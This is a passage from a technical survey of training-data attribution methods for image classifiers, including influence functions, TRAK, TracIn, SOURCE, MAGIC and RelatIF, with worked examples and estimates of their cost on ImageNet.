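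Park and colleagues found two ways to reduce the amount of training needed. One is to use several checkpoints from each training run. With 100 checkpoints in total on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.355 when they came from 100 separate runs, 0.350 from ten runs and 0.329 from five. The other is to stop training early. Networks trained for 10 epochs gave an LDS of 0.265, compared with 0.308 for networks trained for 25. If ImageNet behaves similarly, five or ten runs would give most of the benefit of 100.

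Averaging over networks also means that the scores describe how networks trained by this recipe tend to behave. Someone who wants to know why a particular network, perhaps a downloaded one, misclassified an image gets an explanation based on other networks trained the same way.

### How short can the vectors be?

The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. It guarantees that the projection roughly preserves distances between the images' gradients, using a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of images. But computing influence also involves a matrix inverse, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the lemma does not cover this step.

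For example, suppose the curvature matrix has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and two images have gradients $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Leaving out the factor $1/n$, each image has a self-influence of 1, and their influence on each other is 0. Projecting onto the single direction $(1,1)$ changes the gradients to 10 and 1 and the curvature to 101. The first image keeps a self-influence of $100/101\approx0.99$, but the second drops to $1/101\approx0.01$ because the steep direction contributes 100 of the 101 units of curvature. The two images also now appear to influence each other by about 0.1.

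Hu, Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, projection preserves the scores only if $m$ is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. With a smaller $m$, no guarantee on the relative error is possible. For a large network the rank is typically about the number of training images, which is 640,000 for half of ImageNet. TRAK uses $m = 15{,}000$ and no damping, so it does not faithfully reproduce the undamped influence function, and its predictive accuracy must have another explanation.

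The projection probably helps by acting as damping, as it did for the second image above. Park and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the LDS first rose and then fell as they increased $m$ on two-class CIFAR-10.

With explicit damping, the rank gives way to the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

the same sum that set the minimum batch size for ASTRA. The required $m$ is proportional to $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. For ResNet-50, $d_\lambda$ lies between 43 and about 4,000 at $\lambda=5$, but it could be as high as 23 million at a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. Light damping may therefore need far longer vectors than heavy damping, and it makes little sense to tune $m$ and λ separately.

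The theorem gives only a weak practical guarantee for ImageNet. It limits the error to $\varepsilon$ times the geometric mean of the two images' *undamped* self-influences. With the empirical Fisher and more parameters than images, the undamped self-influence of a training image is typically 1, measured as a change in loss. The damped self-influence averages $d_\lambda/n$, or 0.003 for an effective dimension of 4,000. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would therefore allow errors about 30 times as large as the average damped self-influence, though real errors may be much smaller than this bound.

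Random projection introduces an extra error for queries. A new image's gradient can have a component perpendicular to every training gradient. This component has no effect on the exact scores, but after projection it is no longer quite perpendicular, so it affects the projected scores. This error shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ and grows as damping gets weaker.

### Faster compression

A dense random projection multiplies every gradient entry by $m$ random numbers. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GraSS*, reduce this work by using the zeros in the gradient. A ReLU that outputs zero for an image passes nothing on, so many entries of that image's gradient are zero. (Averaging over a batch destroys the pattern, because different images have different zeros.)

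GraSS first keeps a subset of the gradient's entries, chosen either at random or by an optimization meant to preserve gradient dot products. It then adds each remaining entry, with a random sign, to just one of the $m$ outputs. The time this second stage takes depends on the number of nonzero entries, not on $m$.

Hu, Melkonian and colleagues report speedups of several orders of magnitude, with competitive results on standard measures of attribution quality. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, a variant for linear layers compressed gradients up to 165% faster than the previous best method. For TRAK on ImageNet, training takes 60% of the time, and faster compression could shorten only part of the remaining 40%, which also includes computing the gradients.

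Picking entries at random did badly in Schioppa and colleagues' MNIST test, where 100 randomly chosen parameters had an average precision of only 72.6. GraSS can keep many more entries, which presumably helps compensate for the crude selection.

### Do the flat directions matter?

Arnoldi keeps the steepest directions and discards the rest. Schioppa and colleagues argue that the flat directions add little except noise, and they support this with two lemmas. The first concerns the quadratic function that the iHVP minimizes. Keeping only the top $k$ eigenvectors changes its value at a point $\theta$ by at most $\frac12|\lambda_{k+1}|\,\|\theta\|^2$, and an error of size $\varepsilon$ along the next eigenvector raises it by only $\frac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_{k+1}$. The second lemma, mentioned earlier, shows that noise in the Hessian causes a variance proportional to $1/\lambda_k^2$.

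The first lemma is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody uses the value of the quadratic function. An error of 1 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 raises the function by only 0.005, but it changes the influence score by the query gradient's whole component along that direction, whatever the eigenvalue.

Gradients tend to have small components along flat directions, but dividing by a small eigenvalue compensates for this. Each eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the mean square of the components along its eigenvector of gradients computed with labels drawn from the network's predictions. Averaged over such gradients, every direction with any curvature therefore contributes $\lambda_j/\lambda_j=1$ to the undamped self-influence, again without the factor $1/n$. With damping, each direction contributes $\lambda_j/(\lambda_j+\lambda)$, and the total is the effective dimension.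 Ten eigenvectors contribute at most 10 to this total, which is between 43 and 4,000 for ResNet-50 at $\lambda=5$.

The ASTRA experiment by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since removing the flat directions considerably lowered the LDS on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They warn that projecting gradients onto a smaller subspace may discard these directions.

The two groups ran different tests, though. Schioppa and colleagues used self-influence to find mislabeled images. A wrong label usually produces a large gradient, which shows up in almost any small set of directions, so even a method that ignores curvature does well. The other test, the LDS, depends on how strongly each training image affects other images. If the steep directions represent what most images have in common, as Klochkov and Liu suggest for text, distinguishing the effects of two dog pictures would require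 flatter directions.

The two groups also handled small eigenvalues differently. Schioppa and colleagues were dividing by eigenvalues close to zero when they found that the exact Hessian did worse than its largest eigenvalues alone. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used the Gauss-Newton Hessian with a damping of $10^{-4}$, so no direction's weight could exceed 10,000. They compared dropping flat directions with damping them, and damping worked better.

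Even the MNIST results of Schioppa and colleagues give only partial support for dropping flat directions. On their small network, Arnoldi kept improving as they added eigenvectors. On the larger one, they also ran Arnoldi on an approximate inverse of the Hessian, which favors directions with the smallest eigenvalues. Using ten of these directions gave an average precision of 91.9, compared with 84.0 for the ten with the largest eigenvalues. The approximation used 50 LiSSA steps, too few to distinguish between very flat directions. They rejected this approach because it was slow and brought no gain with 100 directions.

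Flat directions probably carry both signal and noise, and damping or averaging probably works better than removing them. This would explain why, in TRAK, the best $m$ grew as Park and colleagues averaged over more networks: longer vectors would add useful information along with noise that averaging can cancel. All this evidence comes from small images. On ImageNet, ten Arnoldi eigenvectors may be enough to find outliers, but there is little reason to trust them for tracing a prediction to the training examples behind it.

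### Newton steps

TRAK's scoring formula comes from the Newton step, which is related to the influence function but uses the Hessian of the examples that remain after the removal instead of the Hessian of the full training set. The curvature correction in the four-number example at the start was a Newton step, which is exact whenever the loss is quadratic.

Influence functions are more common than Newton steps because they take much less computation when there are many removals to evaluate. They use the same matrix inverse for every set of removed images, while a Newton step needs a new inverse for each set.

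Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, work out when the extra computation pays. Earlier error bounds assumed that the loss curves upward by some minimum amount everywhere, which fails even for plain logistic regression. Theirs needs this only near the end point of the Newton step. For logistic regression with $n$ examples, $d$ random Gaussian features and $k$ removed examples, they find how the errors in the parameters scale, up to logarithmic factors:

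| Removed set | Error of the Newton step | Gap between Newton step and influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |
| Worst case | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

If the gap between the influence function's estimate and the Newton step's is much larger than the Newton step's error, the gap is approximately the influence function's error. For random sets of $k$ removed examples and a model with $d$ features, the ratio of the gap to the Newton step's error is $\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}$, which is about 10 for 10,000 features and 100 removed examples. For worst-case sets, the Newton step is clearly better than the influence function only when $d$ is much larger than $k$.

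When $k$ is much larger than $d$, most of the gap for random sets arises because removing a share of the data shrinks the total curvature by about that share, which the influence function doesn't account for. Rubinstein and Hopkins replace each example's influence with its own single-example Newton step, then multiply by $n/(n-k)$ to correct for the lost curvature. The result is about as accurate as a full Newton step and still adds up over examples. The factor would be 2 for every random half of ImageNet, so it would leave the LDS unchanged.

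The theorem does not cover ImageNet networks directly. It requires a convex loss, which limits it to cases like retraining the last layer or TRAK's linearized regression. It also assumes that $k$ and $d$ are much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For ImageNet, $\sqrt n$ is about 1,100, while TRAK's regression has 15,000 features. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for random sets beyond that limit, but have not proved it.

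For a single image, the Newton correction divides the influence by one minus the image's leverage, which is the fraction of the curvature along the image's gradient that comes from the image itself. Park and colleagues omitted this division from TRAK because it made no difference to the LDS. The average leverage is $m/n$, or about 2% for gradients projected to 15,000 numbers and a training set of half of ImageNet, so the correction is tiny for most images. For an outlier with a leverage of 0.9, it multiplies the influence by ten. This matters little for predicting the effect of training on random halves of the data, but a great deal for estimating the effect of that one image.

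## Models that have not converged: following the training run

Influence functions assume that the final parameters are at a minimum, or close enough to one for damping to compensate. ImageNet classifiers are usually not that close. Another family of methods drops this assumption and follows the steps of the training run.

### Why training stops short of a minimum

ImageNet training recipes fix the number of epochs in advance and lower the learning rate on a schedule. By the end, the steps are so small that the parameters would barely move even far from a minimum, so a flat loss curve is not evidence of having reached one. Basu and colleagues found gradients well above zero in two networks after training. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the norm of the full-dataset gradient increased during ImageNet training, even while the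 optimizers were still making progress, though it decreased on CIFAR-10 with good optimizers.

The gradient can grow while the loss falls if the curvature rises. Along one direction with curvature $h$, at a distance $\delta$ from the lowest point, the loss is $\frac12h\delta^2$ and the slope is $h\delta$. If $\delta$ falls from 1 to 0.3 while $h$ rises from 1 to 9, the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.4, but the slope rises from 1 to 2.7.

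As described earlier, a nonzero gradient adds a term for the unfinished training to the effect of retraining. A second problem is that the influence formula estimates how far the minimum would move, but a run that stops early covers only part of the distance to any minimum, and the smallest fraction along flat directions.

### Two steps by hand

The problem appears in the first worked example, with the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, if training stops early. The model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$, and the gradient of the average loss is $\theta-4$. Two steps from $\theta_0=0$ with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 move the parameter to 0.4 and then 0.76, far short of the minimum at 4.

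If the example 10 has weight $1+\epsilon$, its gradient of $-10$ at the first step raises $\theta_1$ by $0.1\times10/4=0.25$ per unit of $\epsilon$. At the second step its gradient is $-9.6$, which adds 0.24. The second step also shrinks the earlier 0.25 by a tenth, because the step toward 4 is smaller when $\theta$ is higher, so the total is $0.225+0.24=0.465$. Removing the example means setting $\epsilon=-1$, so the predicted change is $-0.465$. Retraining for two steps without the 10 gives an actual change of $-0.471$. The influence formula, evaluated at $\theta=0.76$, predicts $\frac14(0.76-10)=-2.31$.

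For any model, the same calculation for two steps on the full dataset is

$$\frac{d\theta_2}{d\epsilon}=-\frac{\alpha}{n}\Big[(I-\alpha H_1)\,\nabla L(z,\theta_0)+\nabla L(z,\theta_1)\Big],$$

where $H_1$ is the Hessian at $\theta_1$. In a longer run, each nudge from $z$ gets multiplied by a factor $I-\alpha H_t$ for every later step. This is exact unrolling, or unrolled differentiation. It needs no minimum, and it accounts for the learning-rate schedule and for when each image appeared. (With mini-batches, $z$ contributes only at the steps whose batch includes it, and the batch size replaces $n$.)

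| Change in $\theta$ on removing 10 | After 2 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training again | −0.471 | −2.00 |
| Exact unrolling | −0.465 | −1.50 |
| Influence formula | −2.31 | −1.50 |
| Adding up the nudges without the factors | −0.49 | −16.0 |

After 100 steps the run has converged, and unrolling agrees with the influence formula. Both estimates differ from the true change because removing one example in four alters the training set substantially.

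To find the effect of every training image on one query, a program works backward through the training run. It starts with the query's gradient at the final parameters and multiplies it by $I-\alpha H_t$ for each step from last to first. At each step, it also takes the dot product of the current vector with the gradient of each image in the batch. One pass covers all the training images, but it needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order.

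Training a ResNet-9 with 10 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 12 epochs, with batches of 1,000, takes 600 steps. Storing the parameters and the optimizer's momentum at each step takes 48 gigabytes. A common recipe for ResNet-50 on ImageNet uses 90 epochs with batches of 256, or about 450,000 steps, and storing the same data would take 92 terabytes. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the largest network to which exact unrolling was known to have been applied had 300,000 parameters.

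### TracIn leaves out the later steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much simpler method, TracIn. Each training step that uses the image $z$ changes the loss on the query $q$, and TracIn adds up these changes. If every step used a single image, the exact changes for all training images would add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

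For a small step, the fall is about $\alpha\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}\nabla L(z)$. The practical version evaluates this at a few saved checkpoints $\theta_c$ instead of at every step:

$$\text{TracIn}(q,z)=\sum_{c}\alpha_c\,\nabla L(q,\theta_c)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_c).$$

The approximation for a single step is good. On a small MNIST network, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. But TracIn omits the factors $I-\alpha H_t$, so it ignores how later training weakens or strengthens the effect of a step. In the table above, omitting these factors makes little difference after two steps, but after 100 steps it makes the estimate more than ten times as large.

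Garima and colleagues defend their definition on the grounds that TracIn gives credit to each near copy of an influential image, even if deleting one copy would change nothing. Feldman and Zhang's random subsets do the same. This is reasonable for an explanation, but it means the score does not predict the effect of removing an image.

For their ImageNet demonstration, Garima and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs to a top-1 accuracy of 73% and used the checkpoints from epochs 30, 60 and 90. They kept only the last layer's gradients, compressed to 1,472 numbers per image, which takes about 7.5 gigabytes per checkpoint for the whole training set. They first filtered out misclassified training images, whose large gradients put them near the top of the rankings for many queries. The most helpful images mostly had the same label as the query. Harmful images for a church included castles,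 and those for a chameleon included an agama (another lizard), but also broccoli and jackfruit.

They offer these examples as an illustration, not an evaluation. In Park and colleagues' later comparison on ImageNet, TracIn's LDS was close to zero.

### SOURCE divides training into segments

Bae, Lin and colleagues keep the missing factors but approximate them. Their method, SOURCE (Segmented statiOnary UnRolling for Counterfactual Estimation), splits training into a few segments and treats the Hessian $H$, the gradient $g$ of the training image and the learning rate as constant within each one. Over a segment of $K$ steps, the nudges then form a geometric series:

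$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\alpha(I-\alpha H)^{j}g=\frac1n\big(I-(I-\alpha H)^{K}\big)H^{-1}g.$$

The inverse Hessian is back, although nothing in the derivation assumed a minimum. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\sigma$, the weight is about

$$\frac{1-e^{-\alpha K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

This is $1/\sigma$ in steep directions, as in the influence formula, and $\alpha K$ in flat directions, where training ended before the parameters could move further. For the two-step example, SOURCE with one segment gives $-0.44$, close to the true $-0.471$.

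Stopping LiSSA early gives the same weights, and a damping of $\lambda=1/(\alpha K)$ again has nearly the same effect. An ordinary damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the formula can be used to choose λ from the training recipe.

For example, the common ResNet-50 recipe uses a momentum of 0.9, which makes each step about ten times as effective, and a learning rate of 0.1 that drops tenfold after epochs 30 and 60. If each 30 epochs is treated as a segment, the implied λ is $6.7\times10^{-6}$, then $6.7\times10^{-5}$, then $6.7\times10^{-4}$. Even the largest is about 7,500 times smaller than the λ of 5 that Klochkov and Liu used for demonstration. Setting λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue gives $8.2\times10^{-5}$, which is within this range. This supports light damping if the goal is to predict what training would have done, though it assumes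 the Hessian is constant within each segment.

When training is split into several segments, each later segment multiplies the effect of an earlier one by $e^{-\alpha K\sigma}$. Early effects therefore fade along directions of high curvature but persist along flat ones.

In practice, SOURCE uses EK-FAC for the curvature and averages it over the checkpoints in each segment. With six checkpoints, it takes six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment first, so the computation grows with the number of segments rather than the number of checkpoints. The products SOURCE needs resemble an iHVP, so Wang, Nguyen and colleagues could apply ASTRA to it as well.

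Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE on networks of up to 120 million parameters. With one trained model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn on every task. With scores averaged over ten models, it still led on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. But the correlations of all methods dropped sharply when they removed a single training example instead of a larger share of the data.

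The test most relevant to ImageNet used networks whose training was stopped after only three epochs. The researchers trained them on FashionMNIST and a concrete-strength dataset, with 30% of the labels or target values corrupted. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on these networks, although they had done better than TracIn on networks closer to convergence. SOURCE did best on both datasets. An ImageNet network trained for 90 epochs is presumably somewhere between the three-epoch networks and those closer to convergence.

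### MAGIC computes the exact derivative

Exact unrolling is impractical because it stores every intermediate training state. If training is deterministic, a program can instead save a few states and recreate the others by rerunning parts of the training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm called REPLAY. It divides the run into $k$ parts, saves the state at the start of each, and recursively does the same within each part, working from the last to the first. For $T$ steps, it stores on the order of $k\log_kT$ states and runs the training $1+\log_kT$ times.

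For the 450,000 steps of ResNet-50, $k=77$ would require storing about 230 states, which would take 47 gigabytes instead of 92 terabytes. The program would run the training four times, in addition to the backward pass.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used REPLAY to compute the derivative of a query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example. They tested it on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B (two billion parameters) fine-tuned to follow instructions. When a random 1% of the training data was removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss well, whereas the TRAK and EK-FAC estimates were off by orders of magnitude.

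Each query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. Ilyas and Engstrom report that this pass takes 15 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one A100 GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query, but their running time hardly grows with more queries.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share MAGIC's backward passes among queries. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can start from a weighted sum of many query gradients. The researchers choose the weights for each pass and reconstruct the individual scores from the results. They measured MAGIC again without sharing, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-9 with 500 queries and ten training seeds, and got an LDS of 0.91 for removing 1% of the data and 0.78 for removing 5%. With 100 shared passes instead of 500,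 the LDS for 1% removal fell by about half, to 0.45, and with 50 passes it fell to 0.34.

The drop from 0.91 to 0.78 as more images are removed has a different cause. The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of a removal assumes that the effect is linear. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects that adding up the influences of single examples may fail for many closely related ones, and that more computation cannot reduce this error. Gunn's alternative also uses higher derivatives, and its error shrinks with more computation if the model's output responds smoothly enough to the data. Gunn tests it only on microgpt, a minimal language model.

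The linear approximation can fail even for tiny changes. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gives infinite derivatives, because the outcome depends too erratically on the data weights. They changed the training recipe to make this dependence smoother. Ilyas and Engstrom describe an easier fix, training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then miss the data's effect during those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a later validation of MAGIC, also found that MAGIC's accuracy depends on the training recipe, and that the running derivative overflows over a full run. Overflow could be a serious problem on ImageNet, with 450,000 steps instead of 600.

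### The average run and this run

MAGIC also answers a different question from most earlier methods. If $p$ is a prediction and $f$ the output of a network trained with a random seed, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-f)^2\big]=\big(p-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The variance comes from randomness in training rather than from the data, so no attribution method can reduce it. Feldman and Zhang's estimates and the LDS with several seeds per subset therefore concern what training would do on average without a given image. MAGIC fixes the starting point, the order of the images and all other randomness, so the variance is zero and the method estimates what one particular run would have done without the image.

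This removes the noise that made Basu and colleagues' ImageNet test hard to interpret. It also means MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 isn't directly comparable with the scores in earlier sections, most of which came from removing half the data and averaging over seeds. The experiment's own comparison with TRAK also favors MAGIC, because TRAK was designed to predict average behavior and the test measured a single run.

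Whether to measure an image's effect on one training run or its average effect over many runs depends on the purpose. Someone investigating a deployed network's mistake may care only about that network, but cleaning a dataset before retraining requires the average, because the new run will have different randomness. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds would give this average, but would require the full computation for each seed. Bae, Lin and colleagues chose the average for SOURCE because an image's effect on one run may be noisy and specific to that run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* instead applies unrolling to many sampled runs to estimate how the whole distribution of outcomes would change.

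TracIn can answer either question, depending on the version. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the step-by-step version almost certainly gives two identical training images different scores, because they appear at different times in training. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, which brings it closer to the average.

### Where the errors come from

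Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors of unrolling for single training examples. They removed an example from a single training step, finished the run with everything else unchanged, and compared the change in a validation loss with the estimate from unrolling. They separated the errors caused by a mismatch with the actual training procedure from those caused by the approximation itself and those caused by hardware and rounding, which were small.

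The main mismatch was the optimizer. Existing formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but many networks are trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. These are the Spearman correlations on MNIST:

| Network | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
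| Fully connected | 10⁻⁴ | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Fully connected | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻⁴ | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The AdamW formula also did better on two language models, at every learning rate. But at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, even its correlations were only 0.21 and 0.09. The error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps remaining after the removal. For removals very close to the end of training, the correlation was almost perfect at all three rates.

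Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. That may be only part of the explanation, because the efficient SGD implementation they started from also replaces each Hessian with the empirical Fisher. If the AdamW version does too, some of the error comes from that replacement. They did not test MAGIC, which uses exact derivatives.

They also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On MNIST, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, so they could at least flag the least reliable scores.

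Their practical advice is to match the formula to the optimizer and, when choosing training data during a run, to look only a few steps ahead. On MNIST, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. A short horizon helps with data selection but not with explaining a finished ImageNet network, where the effect of an image from the first epoch passes through hundreds of thousands of steps. Most ResNets are trained with SGD and momentum, so the mismatch with AdamW would not arise, but a formula for plain SGD would still leave out the momentum.

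### What these methods would take on ImageNet

Only TracIn seems to have a published run on the full dataset. Garima and colleagues give no running time for theirs, but Park and colleagues' run on a ResNet-18 took 76 minutes on one A100. For the other methods, one can only estimate the computation from smaller experiments and from Feldman and Zhang's rate of 4 GPU-hours per pass for ResNet-50:

| Method | Needed from the training run | Estimated computation for ResNet-50 |
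|---|---|---|
| SOURCE, six checkpoints | Checkpoints and learning rates | 18 passes, or about 72 GPU-hours, for a first group of queries |
| MAGIC | Every source of randomness, including the order of the images | 1,200 to 2,000 GPU-hours per query |

SOURCE needs little enough compute to be practical at this scale, and anyone who saved checkpoints during training can use it. Downloaded networks often come without these checkpoints and almost never come with the order of the training images, which MAGIC requires.

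Even with a complete record of the run, MAGIC is worth the compute only when the influential images are unknown. One suspect image or group of images can be tested with less compute by repeating the run without it, with all the randomness fixed. The repeat takes about 400 GPU-hours and gives the exact effect on every query.

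## Explaining predictions and finding faulty training images

An explanation of a network's prediction, such as why it labeled a photograph a kit fox, is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it matches what the network does. Basu and colleagues take these terms from Jacovi and Goldberg's work on language processing. Influence functions allow a concrete test of faithfulness because their scores predict what the network would have done without certain training images.

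### Looking right and predicting retraining

In the ImageNet test by Basu and colleagues, the training images ranked most influential for the kit fox included a red wolf and a dingo, but also an elephant and an iguana, and the influence estimates had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. Someone shown only the wolf and the dingo would probably accept this ranking as an explanation, but would probably reject it if shown only the elephant and the iguana.

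Their smaller experiments gave similarly mixed results. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the top five training images for an airplane were all airplanes, but the top five for a bird included deer. On CIFAR-100, four of the top five images for one query resembled it. Yet when they tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with several queries, the influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of only 0.15 with the results of retraining.

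Look-alikes are weak evidence that a score has found influential training images. Similar images tend to produce similar gradients, so almost any score built from gradients will return some. Removing them may not change the model's output. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an example with a generated picture of a car. After removing the training images that CLIP (a network often used to compare the content of pictures) rated most similar, and retraining with the same seed, the model still produced a car, as it did after removing random images. This is a single picture, but it shows that training images can closely resemble an output without having much influence on it.

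Training images that look like implausible explanations may still be the more influential ones. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) used logistic regression on MNIST, where influence functions should be accurate. For each of 100 test digits, they removed the training image that the influence function ranked most helpful and retrained with the same seed. These images were mostly odd-looking digits that the model itself misclassified, but removing one raised the loss on its test digit by 0.0106 on average. Removing the nearest neighbor, the training digit with the most similar pixels, raised it by only 0.0048. Each average has a standard error of about 0.0025, so the difference is only suggestive.

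### Why high-loss images dominate

A training image's gradient is proportional to the network's prediction error. An image whose label gets a probability of 0.99 has an error of 0.01, while a mislabeled image whose false label gets 0.05 has an error of 0.95 and, if the images are otherwise similar, a gradient about 95 times as long. The influence score grows in proportion to that length, so a mislabeled image can rank among the most influential for a query even if the two are barely related.

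Influence functions often return the same training images for different test images. Barshan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and looked up the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images, but found only 2,279 different images.

Their remedy, RelatIF, divides each score by a measure of how much the training image affects the model as a whole. Write $I(q,z)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ for the influence without the factor $1/n$. The two versions are

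$$\frac{I(q,z)}{\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{I(q,z)}{\sqrt{I(z,z)}}.$$

The version on the left ranks training images by how much reweighting each one alone could change the query's loss if the parameters may move by at most $\delta$. Changing an image's weight by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by $|\epsilon|\,\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\|$, so the largest permitted $|\epsilon|$ is $\delta/\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\|$. Multiplying this by $|I(q,z)|$ gives the largest possible change in the query's loss. Since $\delta$ is the same for every image, it doesn't affect the ranking. The version on the right limits the average squared change in the model's losses instead of the parameter movement.

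For example, suppose removing an outlier would move a model's two parameters by $(12,5)$, removing a typical image would move them by $(3,4)$, and the gradient of the query's loss is $(0,1)$. Removing the outlier changes the query's loss by 5 and removing the typical image changes it by 4, so an influence function ranks the outlier first. Dividing each change in loss by the length of the corresponding parameter movement, 13 for the outlier and 5 for the typical image, gives 0.38 and 0.80, so the typical image then ranks first.

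These are the results for the top image per query:

| Score | CIFAR-10: different images | CIFAR-10: mean probability of the image's label | MNIST: rise in query loss on removal | MNIST: total change across training losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,279 | 0.43 | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, parameter version | 8,264 | 0.92 | 0.0084 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, loss version | 8,336 | 0.93 | 0.0086 | 0.068 |
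| Nearest neighbor | – | – | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

(The last column is the square root of the sum of squared changes.) The images RelatIF selected were much more specific to the query and had nearly as much effect on it, with about a tenth of the side effects. For a red truck that the network classified as a car, RelatIF returned red cars of a similar shade and shape, which helps explain the mistake.

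On this simple model, though, choosing nearest neighbors by comparing pixels worked about as well as RelatIF by the standard that RelatIF optimizes, which is the rise in query loss divided by the change across the training set. In this table, that ratio is about 0.11 for nearest neighbors, and 0.11 and 0.13 for the two versions of RelatIF. On the convolutional network, RelatIF's choices overlapped with the nearest neighbors by at most 5.6%, but Barshan and colleagues did not retrain that network to see which method was better.

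### Normalizing changes the question

An ordinary influence score estimates the effect of deleting an image. RelatIF ranks images by their effect on the query per unit of change to the model. An image that the network already classifies with near certainty has a tiny gradient, so RelatIF's limit on the change to the model lets the image's weight change by far more than deletion would. Such an image can top the RelatIF list even if deleting it would have no measurable effect. Barshan and colleagues do not claim that either method is better in absolute terms, and say that a data scientist with a suspect dataset may want to see both lists.

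Normalizing also discards the information that identifies wrong labels. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) shows that RelatIF does not depend on the training label when the model has a single output. In that case, the gradient is the prediction error times the derivative of the output, so dividing by the gradient's size cancels everything about the error except its sign. With 1,000 classes, the label's effect does not cancel completely, because the label also affects the gradient's direction.

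On ImageNet, the denominator also takes a lot of computation. An ordinary influence function needs one solve per query, but RelatIF needs $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ or $I(z,z)$ for all 1.28 million training images. These values don't depend on the query, so one can compute them once and store them, but this is practical only with a method that has a fast inverse, such as EK-FAC or projection.

Very heavy damping avoids the need to compute the inverse. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) shows that the parameter version of RelatIF then ranks training images by the cosine of the angle between their gradients and the query's. Bacha and George fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. For one query they show, the cosine picked visually similar images, while influence functions often picked outliers. They conclude that leaving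 out curvature tends to give more coherent explanations, but this is a judgment of how plausible the explanations seem. When Park and colleagues left the inverse matrix out of TRAK, its ability to predict the results of retraining almost disappeared.

Schioppa and colleagues normalized gradients on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. For a picture of strawberries, the top training images without normalization all contained strawberries, but with other objects in the frame or in unusual shapes. With normalization, the images were more ordinary. The strawberry picture came from the training set, and it correctly appeared as its own most helpful image. However, they had limited the search to the ten labels with the highest predicted probability, so images of unrelated objects had little chance of appearing.

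### Which part of the training image?

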